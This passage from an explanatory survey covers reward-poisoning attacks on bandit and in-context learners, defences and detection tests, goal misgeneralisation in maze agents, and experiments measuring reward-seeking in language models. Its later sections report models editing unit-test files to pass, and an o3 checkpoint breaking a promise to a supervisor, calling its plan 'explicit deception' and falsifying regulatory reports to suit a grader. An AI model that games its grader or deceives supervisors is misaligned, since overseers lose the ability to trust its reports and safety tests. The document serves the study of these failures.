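*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) removed that power and covered a much wider class of learners. It uses losses instead of rewards, and both true and altered losses must lie between 0 and 1. The learner can be any algorithm whose regret is at most of order $T^{\alpha}$ for some $½ \le \alpha < 1$, whatever the sequence of losses. Such a learner is called "no-regret" because its average regret per round shrinks to zero. The attacker needs to know only $\alpha$ or an upper bound on it. The proof also assumes that the true losses do not depend on what the learner does.

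In the easier case, the target arm's loss always stays at least $\rho$ below the maximum of 1. The attacker reports a loss of 1 for every other arm and leaves the target's loss unchanged. Each non-target pull adds at least $\rho$ to the learner's observed regret, so the number of such pulls is at most $M T^{\alpha}/\rho$, where $M$ is a constant that depends on the algorithm. The total change to the losses has the same bound.

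If the target action can have the worst possible loss, the attacker must also make its reported loss slightly lower than its true loss. The number of non-target pulls and the total alteration then both grow like $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$. With $\alpha = ½$ and a million rounds, that is about 32,000 times a constant, so control takes considerably more alteration than in the worked UCB example. Ma and Zhou also proved that no attack that works without knowing the learner's algorithm can succeed with less total alteration, up to constants.

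Both results depend on a regret guarantee applying to the rewards the learner reads. A learner under attack behaves exactly as it would in a world where the altered rewards were real, where it performs very well. A smaller $\alpha$, which means a better learner, therefore makes the attack more effective and reduces how much the attacker must change the rewards. The policy that always pulls lever A has no useful regret guarantee and cannot be steered through its rewards.

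### Detecting the alterations

Attacks of this kind leave a trace in an arm's average reward. The running average should settle if the rewards all come from one fixed distribution, but the attacker pushes it sharply lower partway through. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposes a test that computes a confidence interval around the average after each pull. If no single value lies inside all of an arm's intervals, the test reports an attack. The chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most $\delta$, which the designer chooses.

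The test often catches effective attacks on UCB and epsilon-greedy, including those of Jun and colleagues. An attacker can sometimes stay hidden, depending on the gap between the arms and on the learner's first reward. A large first reward protects the learner, because the attacker cannot lower that arm's average below the target's without triggering the alarm. For some learners that choose arms more randomly, Wang and colleagues constructed hidden attacks that almost always succeed. They leave open what a learner should do after the alarm is triggered.

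Other designers build learners that tolerate some false rewards, often by widening the confidence intervals. In a 2018 algorithm by Lykouris and colleagues, regret grows in proportion to the amount of corruption. Jun and colleagues point out that this guarantee assumes the attacker must prepare alterations for every arm before the learner chooses one, whereas the attacker in the worked example sees the choice first.

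The test also assumes that the true rewards never change. This is a serious restriction, because a controller most needs to keep reading its rewards when the best action changes. If the levers' rewards swapped mid-session, an accurate display could set off the alarm.

### A learning algorithm inside a frozen network

The learners in these theorems follow rules that people wrote. In in-context reinforcement learning, the frozen network does the learning itself.

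*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) studies one such system, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. During training, this transformer reads records of actions and rewards from many tasks, and gradient descent adjusts it to name the best action in each task. The designers then freeze the weights and give the network a new task with an empty record. As the record fills, the network's choices improve. False entries in the record can corrupt the computation that produces those choices, whether or not it involves internal search.

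In the main experiment, each task was a bandit with five arms and 500 rounds. Each arm's mean reward was a random number between 0 and 1, and the noise level was 0.3. In each round, the attacker had a 40 percent chance of adding an offset to the reward, and the offset depended on the arm. A penalty discouraged offsets whose combined size exceeded 3. That threshold is high, because subtracting 3 from one arm's reward 40 percent of the time lowers its average by 1.2, which is more than any possible gap between two arms' mean rewards. The attacker learned its offsets by trial and error to reduce the controller's true reward.

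To defend the network, the researchers continued training it under attack. In each of 20 training rounds, it played 200 tasks, each with its own attacker. The attackers then adjusted their offsets, and the network practised identifying the best arm from the falsified records. The table shows regret over 500 rounds of play. Picking arms at random would give a regret of about 167.

| Learner | True rewards | Attacker trained against it | Random offsets |
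|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| Adversarially trained transformer | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| Thompson sampling, robust version | 10.2 | 92.5 | 33.9 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 | 38.1 |
| UCB, robust version | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |

Thompson sampling, another classic bandit algorithm, picks each arm with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. The robust versions, which other researchers designed to withstand false rewards, helped very little even after tuning. The standard transformer did better than all four classic algorithms under attack, but its regret still rose fivefold.

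Adversarial training cut that regret by more than half and worsened performance only slightly when the rewards were true. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the network has learned which kinds of task are likely, so alterations that would imply an implausible task have less effect. The defence also worked against attackers trained on the other learners. It reduced regret less when attackers could alter fewer rewards. Under attackers trained against the defended network, the standard network had a regret of 22.2 when they could alter 10 percent of rewards and 34.6 at 20 percent, while the defended network had 14.1 and 17.5.

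But the defense did not help against random offsets, and the network performed worse under them than under the attacker it was trained against. It seems to have learned to correct one pattern of false rewards rather than to rely less on rewards in general.

A stronger attacker exposed the same weakness. It was also a transformer, and it read the history of the game and could adapt its alterations during play. Against it, the defended network's regret rose to 88.1, compared with 97.9 for the undefended network, a difference well within the experiment's uncertainty. Training against the adaptive attacker lowered this to 37.1, but regret with true rewards rose to 21.3, nearly twice that of the standard network.

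The approach also worked in a task with movement, on a five-by-five grid with one goal worth 1 point per step and another worth 2. The standard network collected 306.8 points with true rewards, but only 143.5 under an attacker trained against it. The defended network collected 242.2 points under its own attacker and 267.4 with true rewards, so the defence reduced performance with true rewards more here than in the bandit.

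To use this defence, designers need a source of correct actions during training, access to tasks with true rewards, and a fair idea of which tasks the controller will meet. They must also decide in advance which attackers to prepare for. The defence depends heavily on the training actions being correct. When the researchers replaced 30 percent of them with the second-best arm, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2, and regret with true rewards doubled to 25.9.

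### Rewards in a language model's prompt

Language models can also learn from rewards in their prompts without being trained specifically for bandits. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) asked models to sort customers' banking questions into 77 categories. The model then received feedback in its prompt on whether each answer was right. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6 to 72 percent with its weights frozen and only a random sample of its past successes in the prompt.

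The researchers also falsified the feedback given to a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows its accuracy on the banking questions and on CLINC150, a similar test with 150 categories. In these runs the prompt included failures as well as successes, except when there was no feedback.

| Feedback in the prompt | Banking questions | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 17.2% | 24.6% |
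| True | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| 10 percent inverted | 39.4% | 58.6% |
| All inverted | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| No feedback, past answers only | 30.8% | 38.8% |

Inverting every reward removed much of the model's improvement but did not push it below its starting point, whereas it would make the lever-puller do worse than when it started. One reason may be that the lever-puller can infer the right lever from learning that the other is wrong, while ruling out one of 77 categories still leaves the model with 76 to choose from. The model can also guess from the category names, and it learned poorly from negative feedback even when that feedback was true. No attacker was trying to promote a particular answer in these tests, though.

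In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an attacker tried to steer a language model toward a particular choice. The model chose between two planets 100 times in search of gold coins. The attacker decided when each planet would give a reward, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so neither was better overall. It planned the timing by practising on a small network that imitated the language model's choices, so it did not need the model's weights.

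| Model | Chose the target planet before | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

The three models that ended above 90 percent were easy to control because they tended to settle on the first planet that gave them a coin and stay there through long runs without another, when human players would switch. The coins were real within the game, so this was control through the timing of true rewards, not tampering in the strict sense. An attacker who could falsify the rewards would have found this easier. All four models are now several generations old.

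Other evidence suggests that language models sometimes ignore rewards altogether. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), models chose among three arms, each of which gave the same reward on every pull, so one pull of each was enough to find the best. Changing only the arms' text labels moved the models from near-optimal to near-worst behaviour. A model that follows an attractive label over the rewards it has received is harder to mislead with false rewards, but anyone who writes the labels can steer it.

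### Has the world changed, or only the reports?

A controller may be unable to tell a real change in its rewards from a false report of one. Suppose lever A has been giving rewards and lever B has not, and the reports then reverse. The levers may have swapped, or the display may have started to show the opposite of every result. Both explanations predict the same reports on every later pull, so further experience cannot show which is true. Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017 and concluded that a learner needs some other information about the source of its rewards.

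Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested whether language models can judge a source's honesty by comparing a reported result with the true one. The models read the history of a two-option game and a verified record of one round, which showed the true result beside the reported one. Under the stated rules, a source that starts inverting results never stops, so one comparison is enough to tell whether the source is inverting them. Each model answered with a single letter and no written reasoning.

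Qwen2.5-72B identified an inverting source every time, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in more than 99 percent of cases. Both were much worse at recognising an honest source. Even when nothing in the game had changed and the record matched the report, Qwen called the source dishonest 38 percent of the time and Llama 26 percent. The errors depended on irrelevant details, mainly the round the record covered for Qwen and the letter that stood for "honest" for Llama. When the prompt stated that nothing had changed, both models answered correctly at least 96 percent of the time, so misreading the question does not explain these errors. Llama's figure is less secure than Qwen's because it fails one of the study's own checks when that check is applied to this case alone.

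A controller with this bias would often discard true rewards after a successful check. But the models did not consistently act on their verdicts. In separate prompts with the same histories, Nik Khah asked them to choose between two new options that the same source had reported on. If the source inverts every result, the right choice is the option it reported as losing. In more than 80 percent of the cases where the Qwen models had correctly identified the source as dishonest, they still chose the option it reported as winning.

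## Does a controller follow the signal or a goal fixed in training?

The bandit-playing transformer changed its choices when an attacker falsified its rewards. This does not show whether reward was its goal, because a controller can also use rewards as information while pursuing a goal that training stored in its weights. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish *internalisation*, in which training writes the goal into the weights, from *modelling*, in which training teaches the network to pursue whatever its model of the world currently represents as the goal. A network that models its goal is like a courier who reads the address off each parcel instead of memorising it, so swapping the label can send the courier elsewhere.

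### The altered-reward test

Hubinger's proposed experiment swaps the label on a trained controller:

1. Train a controller whose inputs include its reward from the previous step, and give it a memory so that it can keep track of rewards over many steps.
2. Freeze the weights and change the rule that produces the displayed reward.
3. Score the resulting behaviour twice, once by the old reward and once by the new one.

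Suppose a controller starts midway between a red pad and a blue pad that are ten steps apart. Training gave it a point for every step it spent on the red pad. In the test, which lasts 100 steps, the display shows a point for each step on the blue pad and nothing for the red one. These are the predictions, with scores worked out for this example:

| Controller | Behaviour | Old reward | New reward |
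|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | Goes to the red pad and stays | 96 | 0 |
| Fixed goal, but unfamiliar readings disrupt it | Wanders | Low | Low |
| Signal-following | Tries the red pad, reads 0, moves to the blue pad | 1 | 86 |

Low scores on both rewards are the least informative result, because even a signal-following controller would produce them if it couldn't work out where the new reward came from. The test needs two rewards that conflict, since otherwise a single route could score well on both. The rewards also need to arrive repeatedly, because if the episode ends at the first reward, as it does in many games, the controller never gets to act on what it reads.

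Hubinger suggested comparing this controller with variants that receive different information about reward. One never sees its reward, so it has to rely on its weights and its other inputs. Another sees the reward for every available action before each move. If most steps bring some reward, this controller can pick the action with the largest number without learning much about the task, so following the display is useful even when the reward rule never changes. Other variants make the displayed reward less reliable by adding noise, or pass it through a random, untrained network so that a higher number doesn't necessarily mean a better result.

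### What following the display would show

If the reward rule never changed in training and the controller observes everything that determines its reward, it doesn't need to use the display, just as in the two-lever example when the same lever always gives the reward. If the experimenter then alters the display, the controller's behavior will probably stay the same or become erratic. The table lists both results as signs of a fixed goal, but they may only mean that the controller never needed the display.

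If the red pad gave points in some training episodes and the blue pad in others, and nothing else distinguished the episodes, a controller would have to read its rewards to do well. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes controllers trained on tasks that vary in this way.

An experimenter can therefore get either result by choosing the training. It would be more useful to measure how much variety in training it takes to change the result. Experimenters could train a series of controllers, with the blue pad giving the reward in 0, 1, 5, 20 and 50 percent of episodes, and see at what percentage the controllers begin to follow the display.

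A controller may follow the display without having the displayed reward as its goal. Experiments in Alver and Precup (2021), *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, suggest that the memory of such a network holds a *belief state*, a running estimate of which task it is facing. On this view, the controller that leaves the red pad has inferred that this is a blue-pad episode. It is still pursuing the true reward, but the display has misled it about where that reward is.

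A controller can also infer its position from rewards. Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, trained policies that receive only their past rewards and actions, with no image or position. In the simplest task, the policy moves a point towards a target, and the reward falls off exponentially with distance, so the policy can estimate its position from how the reward changes as it moves. It reached 95 percent of the performance of a policy that saw the full state, compared with 66 percent for balancing a pole on a cart and 70 percent for a car-racing game. In the racing game, the car sometimes left the centre of the track and used the change in reward to work out how to correct its course.

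This only works if the reward varies over most of the space, and Byrd and colleagues also needed an expert policy with full observations to guide the training. Performance falls as the task gets more dimensions. In versions of the point task, policies that received only rewards as input got 99 percent of the maximum reward in one dimension but 57 percent in six.

Byrd and colleagues did not falsify any rewards, but a false reward would presumably mislead such a controller about its position. Halving every number on the display could show whether a controller uses the reward to locate itself or simply seeks the highest reading. A controller that seeks the highest reading should still settle on the target, because the reading is still highest there. But if the true reward at distance $d$ is $e^{-d}$, the halved display reads 0.5 at the target, which in training corresponded to a distance of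 about 0.7. A controller that uses the number to locate itself would therefore tend to move off the target.

Another ambiguity applies only to systems that know something about their own training. A language model might do what its grader rewards because approval is its goal, or because it expects developers to modify a model that displeases the grader. OpenAI notes that the definition of reward-seeking covers both. A follow-up post, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, says that Højmark and colleagues' results do not distinguish between them either, and suggests that current models mostly seek approval for its own sake. To tell the motives apart, the post proposes changing what a model believes about the grader's power over its long-term goals, while leaving its beliefs about the grader's preferences alone. A model that seeks approval only for its own sake should not react to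 this change.

### The nearest experiments

A search of the literature found no published run of Hubinger's full test. *questions 02.20.25* (2025), a researcher's public notes, plans one but reports no results. It also sketches a version in which a controller can chase monsters away and a camera displays a score that is low whenever monsters are in view. After training, the score stops matching the world and may even be inverted. The researcher predicts that the controller will probably still chase the monsters. But if the controller can see the monsters directly, and the camera was always accurate in training, it would probably chase them whatever its goal was, because it never needed the camera.

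Other experiments cover parts of the test. Sasnauskas and colleagues falsified the rewards of a trained controller, but their regret figures measure only true reward, so they do not show how much false reward the controller earned. The researchers suggest that such experiments are rare because most research on falsified rewards studies controllers that do not react to rewards after training, and so concerns attacks during training.

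*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) tested a different signal, a goal that the agent receives as an input. The agents had trained on many goals, but each goal had lasted a whole episode. In 500 test tasks, the researchers changed the goal a third of the way through a lengthened episode. After the change, the agent scored almost exactly as well as one that had started afresh with the new goal. The agent was clearly following the signal, and it could not have done well in training without doing so.

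In related experiments on language models, Højmark and colleagues altered what the models believed about their graders. A podcast episode, *Why Letting an AI Watch Its Own Scoreboard Can Quietly Overwrite Its Safety* (2026), describes another language-model test, MoneyWorld, in which training rewards the money an action earns while the experimenters separately record the action's true quality.

### When the fixed goal is the wrong one

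A controller with a fixed goal can resist false rewards and still fail its designers, because the goal need not be the one they rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of this in deep reinforcement learning. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a controller keeps its skills in an unfamiliar environment but earns little reward because it competently pursues something else. They trained controllers on simple video games in which a proxy matched the true reward, or nearly did, and then separated the two:

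| Game | In training | In the test | What the controller did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time (102 cases) |
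| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

In the top right corner of the screen, the last game shows pictures of the keys already collected. The controller occasionally pursued its proxy so far that it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these pictures.

In CoinRun, a controller that only runs right will hit some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often a policy would hit the coin if the coin were invisible. Their controller hit it more often than that, but still generally ignored it.

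It isn't always clear which proxy a controller has learned, or whether it has learned only one. The training method behind these controllers uses an *actor*, which chooses the actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest at the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the actor was also heading for the wall by letting it walk through. In all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic valued being at the wall.

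To distinguish goal misgeneralisation from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the controller's path $\tau$. They call it goal misgeneralisation when the controller earns little reward in the test and, on average over its paths,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the path averaged over policies that each pursue some reward, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is the same average over policies with no assumed goal. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed under this test. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for the video games Langosco and colleagues inferred the goals from what the controllers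 did.

More varied training reduces the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the CoinRun training levels greatly improved the results. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), replicated the original failure and found that a controller trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 percent of the level could find them anywhere. The maze controller needed more variety, and kept using location as a proxy until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region.

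### Moving the target inside a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of these maze controllers, a network with 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. They tested the network on about 5,000 new mazes, at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate. It went to the cheese in 71.4 percent of them.

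A simple statistical model that used three distances, including the distance from this square to the cheese, predicted the controller's choice 82.4 percent of the time. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps needed to reach it. The controller seems to have had at least two goals, with the layout of the maze influencing which one it pursued.

About halfway through the network, a layer produces 128 grids of numbers, called channels. In 11 of them, the high values followed the cheese around the maze. To check that these channels affected the controller's behaviour, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with ones recorded in a different maze. This changed the most likely move at the deciding square in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The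 channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, along with some other information.

The researchers then set one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value, at a position matching a place they chose in the maze. The controller often went there and ignored the real cheese. This control was only partial, and it worked best for places near the route to the top right corner. In small mazes without cheese, the controller's average probability per step of following the direct path to the chosen square was 0.647 with this edit. Editing all 11 channels raised it only to 0.695. Placing cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

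The network in these results both follows a signal and has a goal fixed in training. Training stored a tendency to approach cheese in the weights, but the network got the cheese's location from the image at every step. Someone without access to the network could presumably move its target by altering the image. A false reward would have no effect, because the network does not read its reward. A controller with a fixed goal can therefore still be steered through the readings it uses to locate that goal.

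Other networks may not represent each target so separately. A later study of a game-playing agent, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, found that the same channels represented all the objects in the game and distinguished them by activation strength.

### Which proxy training selects

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how common revealing levels have to be. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that are revealing, meaning that pursuing the proxy in them reduces true reward, and scale the return in every level to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in each revealing level and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best policy's. If training stops once a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and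 $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can end with this policy.

The experiments produced the outcome that the theorem shows is possible. In two of the three maze games, ordinary training produced controllers that pursued the proxy unless at least about 10 percent of the levels were revealing. In the third, where the cheese usually sat on a dish and the proxy was to go to the dish, 1 percent was enough to prevent this.

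Abdel Sadek and colleagues address this by changing which levels the controller trains on. A second program looks for the levels with the highest regret, where the controller falls furthest short of the best possible return, and uses them more often. A controller that always runs to the corner does badly whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels become more common in training. They proved that, when the controller can see the whole level, a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best on any mix of the available levels.

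The strongest version of this method avoided the proxy at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000. However, it used the exact best return for each level, which designers usually have to estimate. With estimated returns, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. The method also needs a correct reward in the revealing levels and a way to generate those levels.

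How often revealing levels appear cannot explain which proxy a controller learns when several fit the training equally well. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with 108 maze controllers. Twelve had trained to reach a single object, such as a red cross, and 96 had trained on one object and then another. Each controller then faced 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. In about 90 percent of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one a controller would choose more often. The controllers' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required this.

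The order of training also left a mark. Brown and Young model a controller as assigning a value to each colour and shape, and an object's value as the sum of the two. If all features are equally easy to learn, training on a goal object updates the values as follows:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{c - \phi \cdot w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

Here $w$ lists the values of the features, $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the goal object and a 0 for the rest, and $c$ is the value that the object reaches by the end of training. Whatever value the object still lacks is divided equally among its features. With $c = 1$ and all values starting at 0, the formula gives:

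| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Black cross | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A controller that trains on red crosses and then black ones ends up valuing red twice as much as black, although red objects brought no reward in the second stage. The cross shape already supplies half the black cross's value, so black gains less. Brown and Young's controllers showed the same effects, with early preferences persisting and repeated features growing stronger and holding back the learning of new ones.

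The full model also lets some features be easier to learn than others. When Brown and Young fitted it only to controllers trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of controllers trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the differences between controllers.

Shape generally mattered more than colour in these experiments, whereas Langosco and colleagues' controller usually chose the yellow gem over the red line. Chance may explain some of this disagreement. In a simplified version of the line-and-gem maze, changing only the random seed used in training can change which object the controller usually chooses. Brown and Young trained each of their controllers with only one seed.

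## Do language models act on what they believe is rewarded?

The maze controllers in Brown and Young's experiments saw coloured shapes and learned in training to prefer some to others, but they could not infer what their designers rewarded. A language model seldom sees its reward while running either, but its training text includes a great deal about reinforcement learning, unit tests and benchmarks, and it can often infer what kind of program will score its answer. The signal it acts on is then its own belief about the grader, which someone can change without touching any reward.

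*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model given the odd-number request described earlier returned 4 to suit a grader that rewarded even numbers. In another hand-picked transcript, a model found that a hidden grading script checked for a certain code pattern, and it added the pattern to a program that did not need it.

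Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints of o3, copies saved at different points in its training, on tasks designed to draw out reward-seeking. The checkpoints reasoned openly about a grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but their final actions targeted the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so reading a model's reasoning misses some cases.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is not a reliable test either, because the model may recognise the test. One model sided with users against the grader's stated preference because it expected graders to reward that, so it looked loyal to users when it was seeking reward.

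### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues instead put the belief into the model's weights. In their method, synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes news articles, memos and textbook pages that treat an invented fact as true. The researchers then train the model under study on these documents as if they were ordinary text, using about 4,600 for each belief. The documents describe what somebody rewards or prefers but never show an AI acting on that information, because the model might simply imitate such an example.

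The invented facts concern three choices of Python style that have no right answer: whether to build a list with a loop or with a *list comprehension*, which does the same job in a single line; whether to use single or double quotation marks; and whether a program should catch its errors or stop when one occurs.

Suppose a model learns from documents that the grader rewards comprehensions, and begins to write more of them. It may be trying to satisfy the grader, it may have inferred that users like comprehensions, or the documents may just have made comprehensions come to mind more easily. When the researchers taught single beliefs to models trained to please a known party, behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse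 EU law, and started using comprehensions.

The final version of the method therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. In other pairs, the grader's opponent is OpenAI's leadership, representing the developer, or a fictional EU regulation that a model has little reason to care about. The *grader gap* is the difference in behaviour between the two copies:

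$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the share of answers with feature $f$, such as a comprehension. $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the opposing party, and the subscripts show what each of them wants. These invented rates show how the gap works:

| Model | Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Grader wants loops, users want comprehensions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
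| Sides with the grader | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
| Sides with users | 40% | 70% | −30 points |
| Likes comprehensions regardless | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Gives both parties equal weight | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The gap measures only how much more the grader influences the model than the particular opponent in the test does. A gap of zero can therefore mean that both influence the model equally or that neither influences it at all.

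Differences in percentage points also shrink when a model nearly always or almost never uses a feature, so for most comparisons the researchers convert each rate $R$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting. A change from 40 to 70 percent then becomes a gap of 1.25. A change from 96 to 99 percent becomes a slightly larger gap, 1.42, because the share of answers without the feature falls to a quarter of what it was.

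### Trying the method on models with known dispositions

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the model whom to please, kept the runs in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning to remove any trace of the instruction, and trained it on the result.

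On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party each version was trained to please. For example, the grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions. But on three other kinds of coding task, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, which had been the least effective, and note that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. Compared with the original, the user-pleasing version's gap had still moved towards users. The measure therefore seems more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for deciding which party a single model puts first.

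Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that allowed a more independent check. It had trained them on coding problems scored by unit tests, and both had learned to pass by editing the test files. This is a form of *reward hacking*, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The table gives the gaps on comprehensions in short Python tasks.

| Model | Average gap against all three opponents | Gap against users alone |
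|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 33 points | 29 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, reward hacker | 86 points | 83 points |
| Kimi K2.5, original | 2 points | 0 points |
| Kimi K2.5, reward hacker | 15 points | 7 points |

The synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that training had taught these models something more general than one specific exploit. Kimi's behavior changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned less from the reward-hacking training. But Kimi comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, so they may have been less relevant to it. In one of the other coding tasks, Kimi's gaps were smaller or negative, with wide uncertainty.

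### The grader gap during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions of belief. They tested the copies on 14 coding tasks.

The average gap rose between the earliest and latest checkpoints whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It stayed flat or changed comparatively little when both parties were drawn from users, leadership and EU law. Training had therefore not made the model more responsive to authorities in general.

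The same pattern could also appear if the model had always leaned towards the grader and only became better at recalling the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and found that none adequately explained the rise.

The estimated probability that the average gap had risen rounded to 1.000 for each of the three pairings with the grader. This estimate accounts for chance variation in the model's answers, but not for how the result might change with another set of documents or a second run of o3's training. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved a promise, where the probability was at least 0.99 for every grader pairing. Results were mixed on coding problems with an ethical dilemma and on a set of standard programming exercises.

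### Honesty that depended on the grader

Because a disagreement over quotation marks is harmless, Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In the promise task, the model must assure a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its work. The documents now described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and leaders who demanded honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

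| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 runs, so the sampling error is 3 to 6 points either way. The late checkpoint went against its developer's supposed wishes in both conditions, breaking promises in one and keeping them in the other.

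The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents. The documents describing a grader that rewarded task completion therefore changed little, perhaps because the model already believed this. The documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty removed most of the promise-breaking. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after seeing either set, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty.

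In one selected transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated any lie as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader ran unit tests, and that these would fail if the model stayed honest. It made the promise, broke it by using the tool, and described its plan as "explicit deception". The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. Belief about the grader had a small effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one.

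These results make good behaviour in a safety test harder to interpret. A model that keeps its promises because it believes honesty earns a high score may pass the test, then break its promises when it expects a different grader or no grader.

### A replication that found no effect

The o3 result comes from a single training run of a model that is now several generations old. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), the first attempt to replicate the result elsewhere, applied the method to Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

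The null result on Olmo could mean that Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking, or that the method did not work on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could have either cause. Even in their own experiments, models sometimes answered direct questions about the invented facts correctly but failed to recall them during a task.

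Finetuning on the documents could have changed more than the intended belief, and Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the finetuned copies with the originals on unrelated prompts. The results could also favour one party if its documents were more believable, although this would not explain why the gap grew from one checkpoint to the next when the documents stayed the same. More capable models may eventually notice that someone has implanted a belief and hide their usual response.

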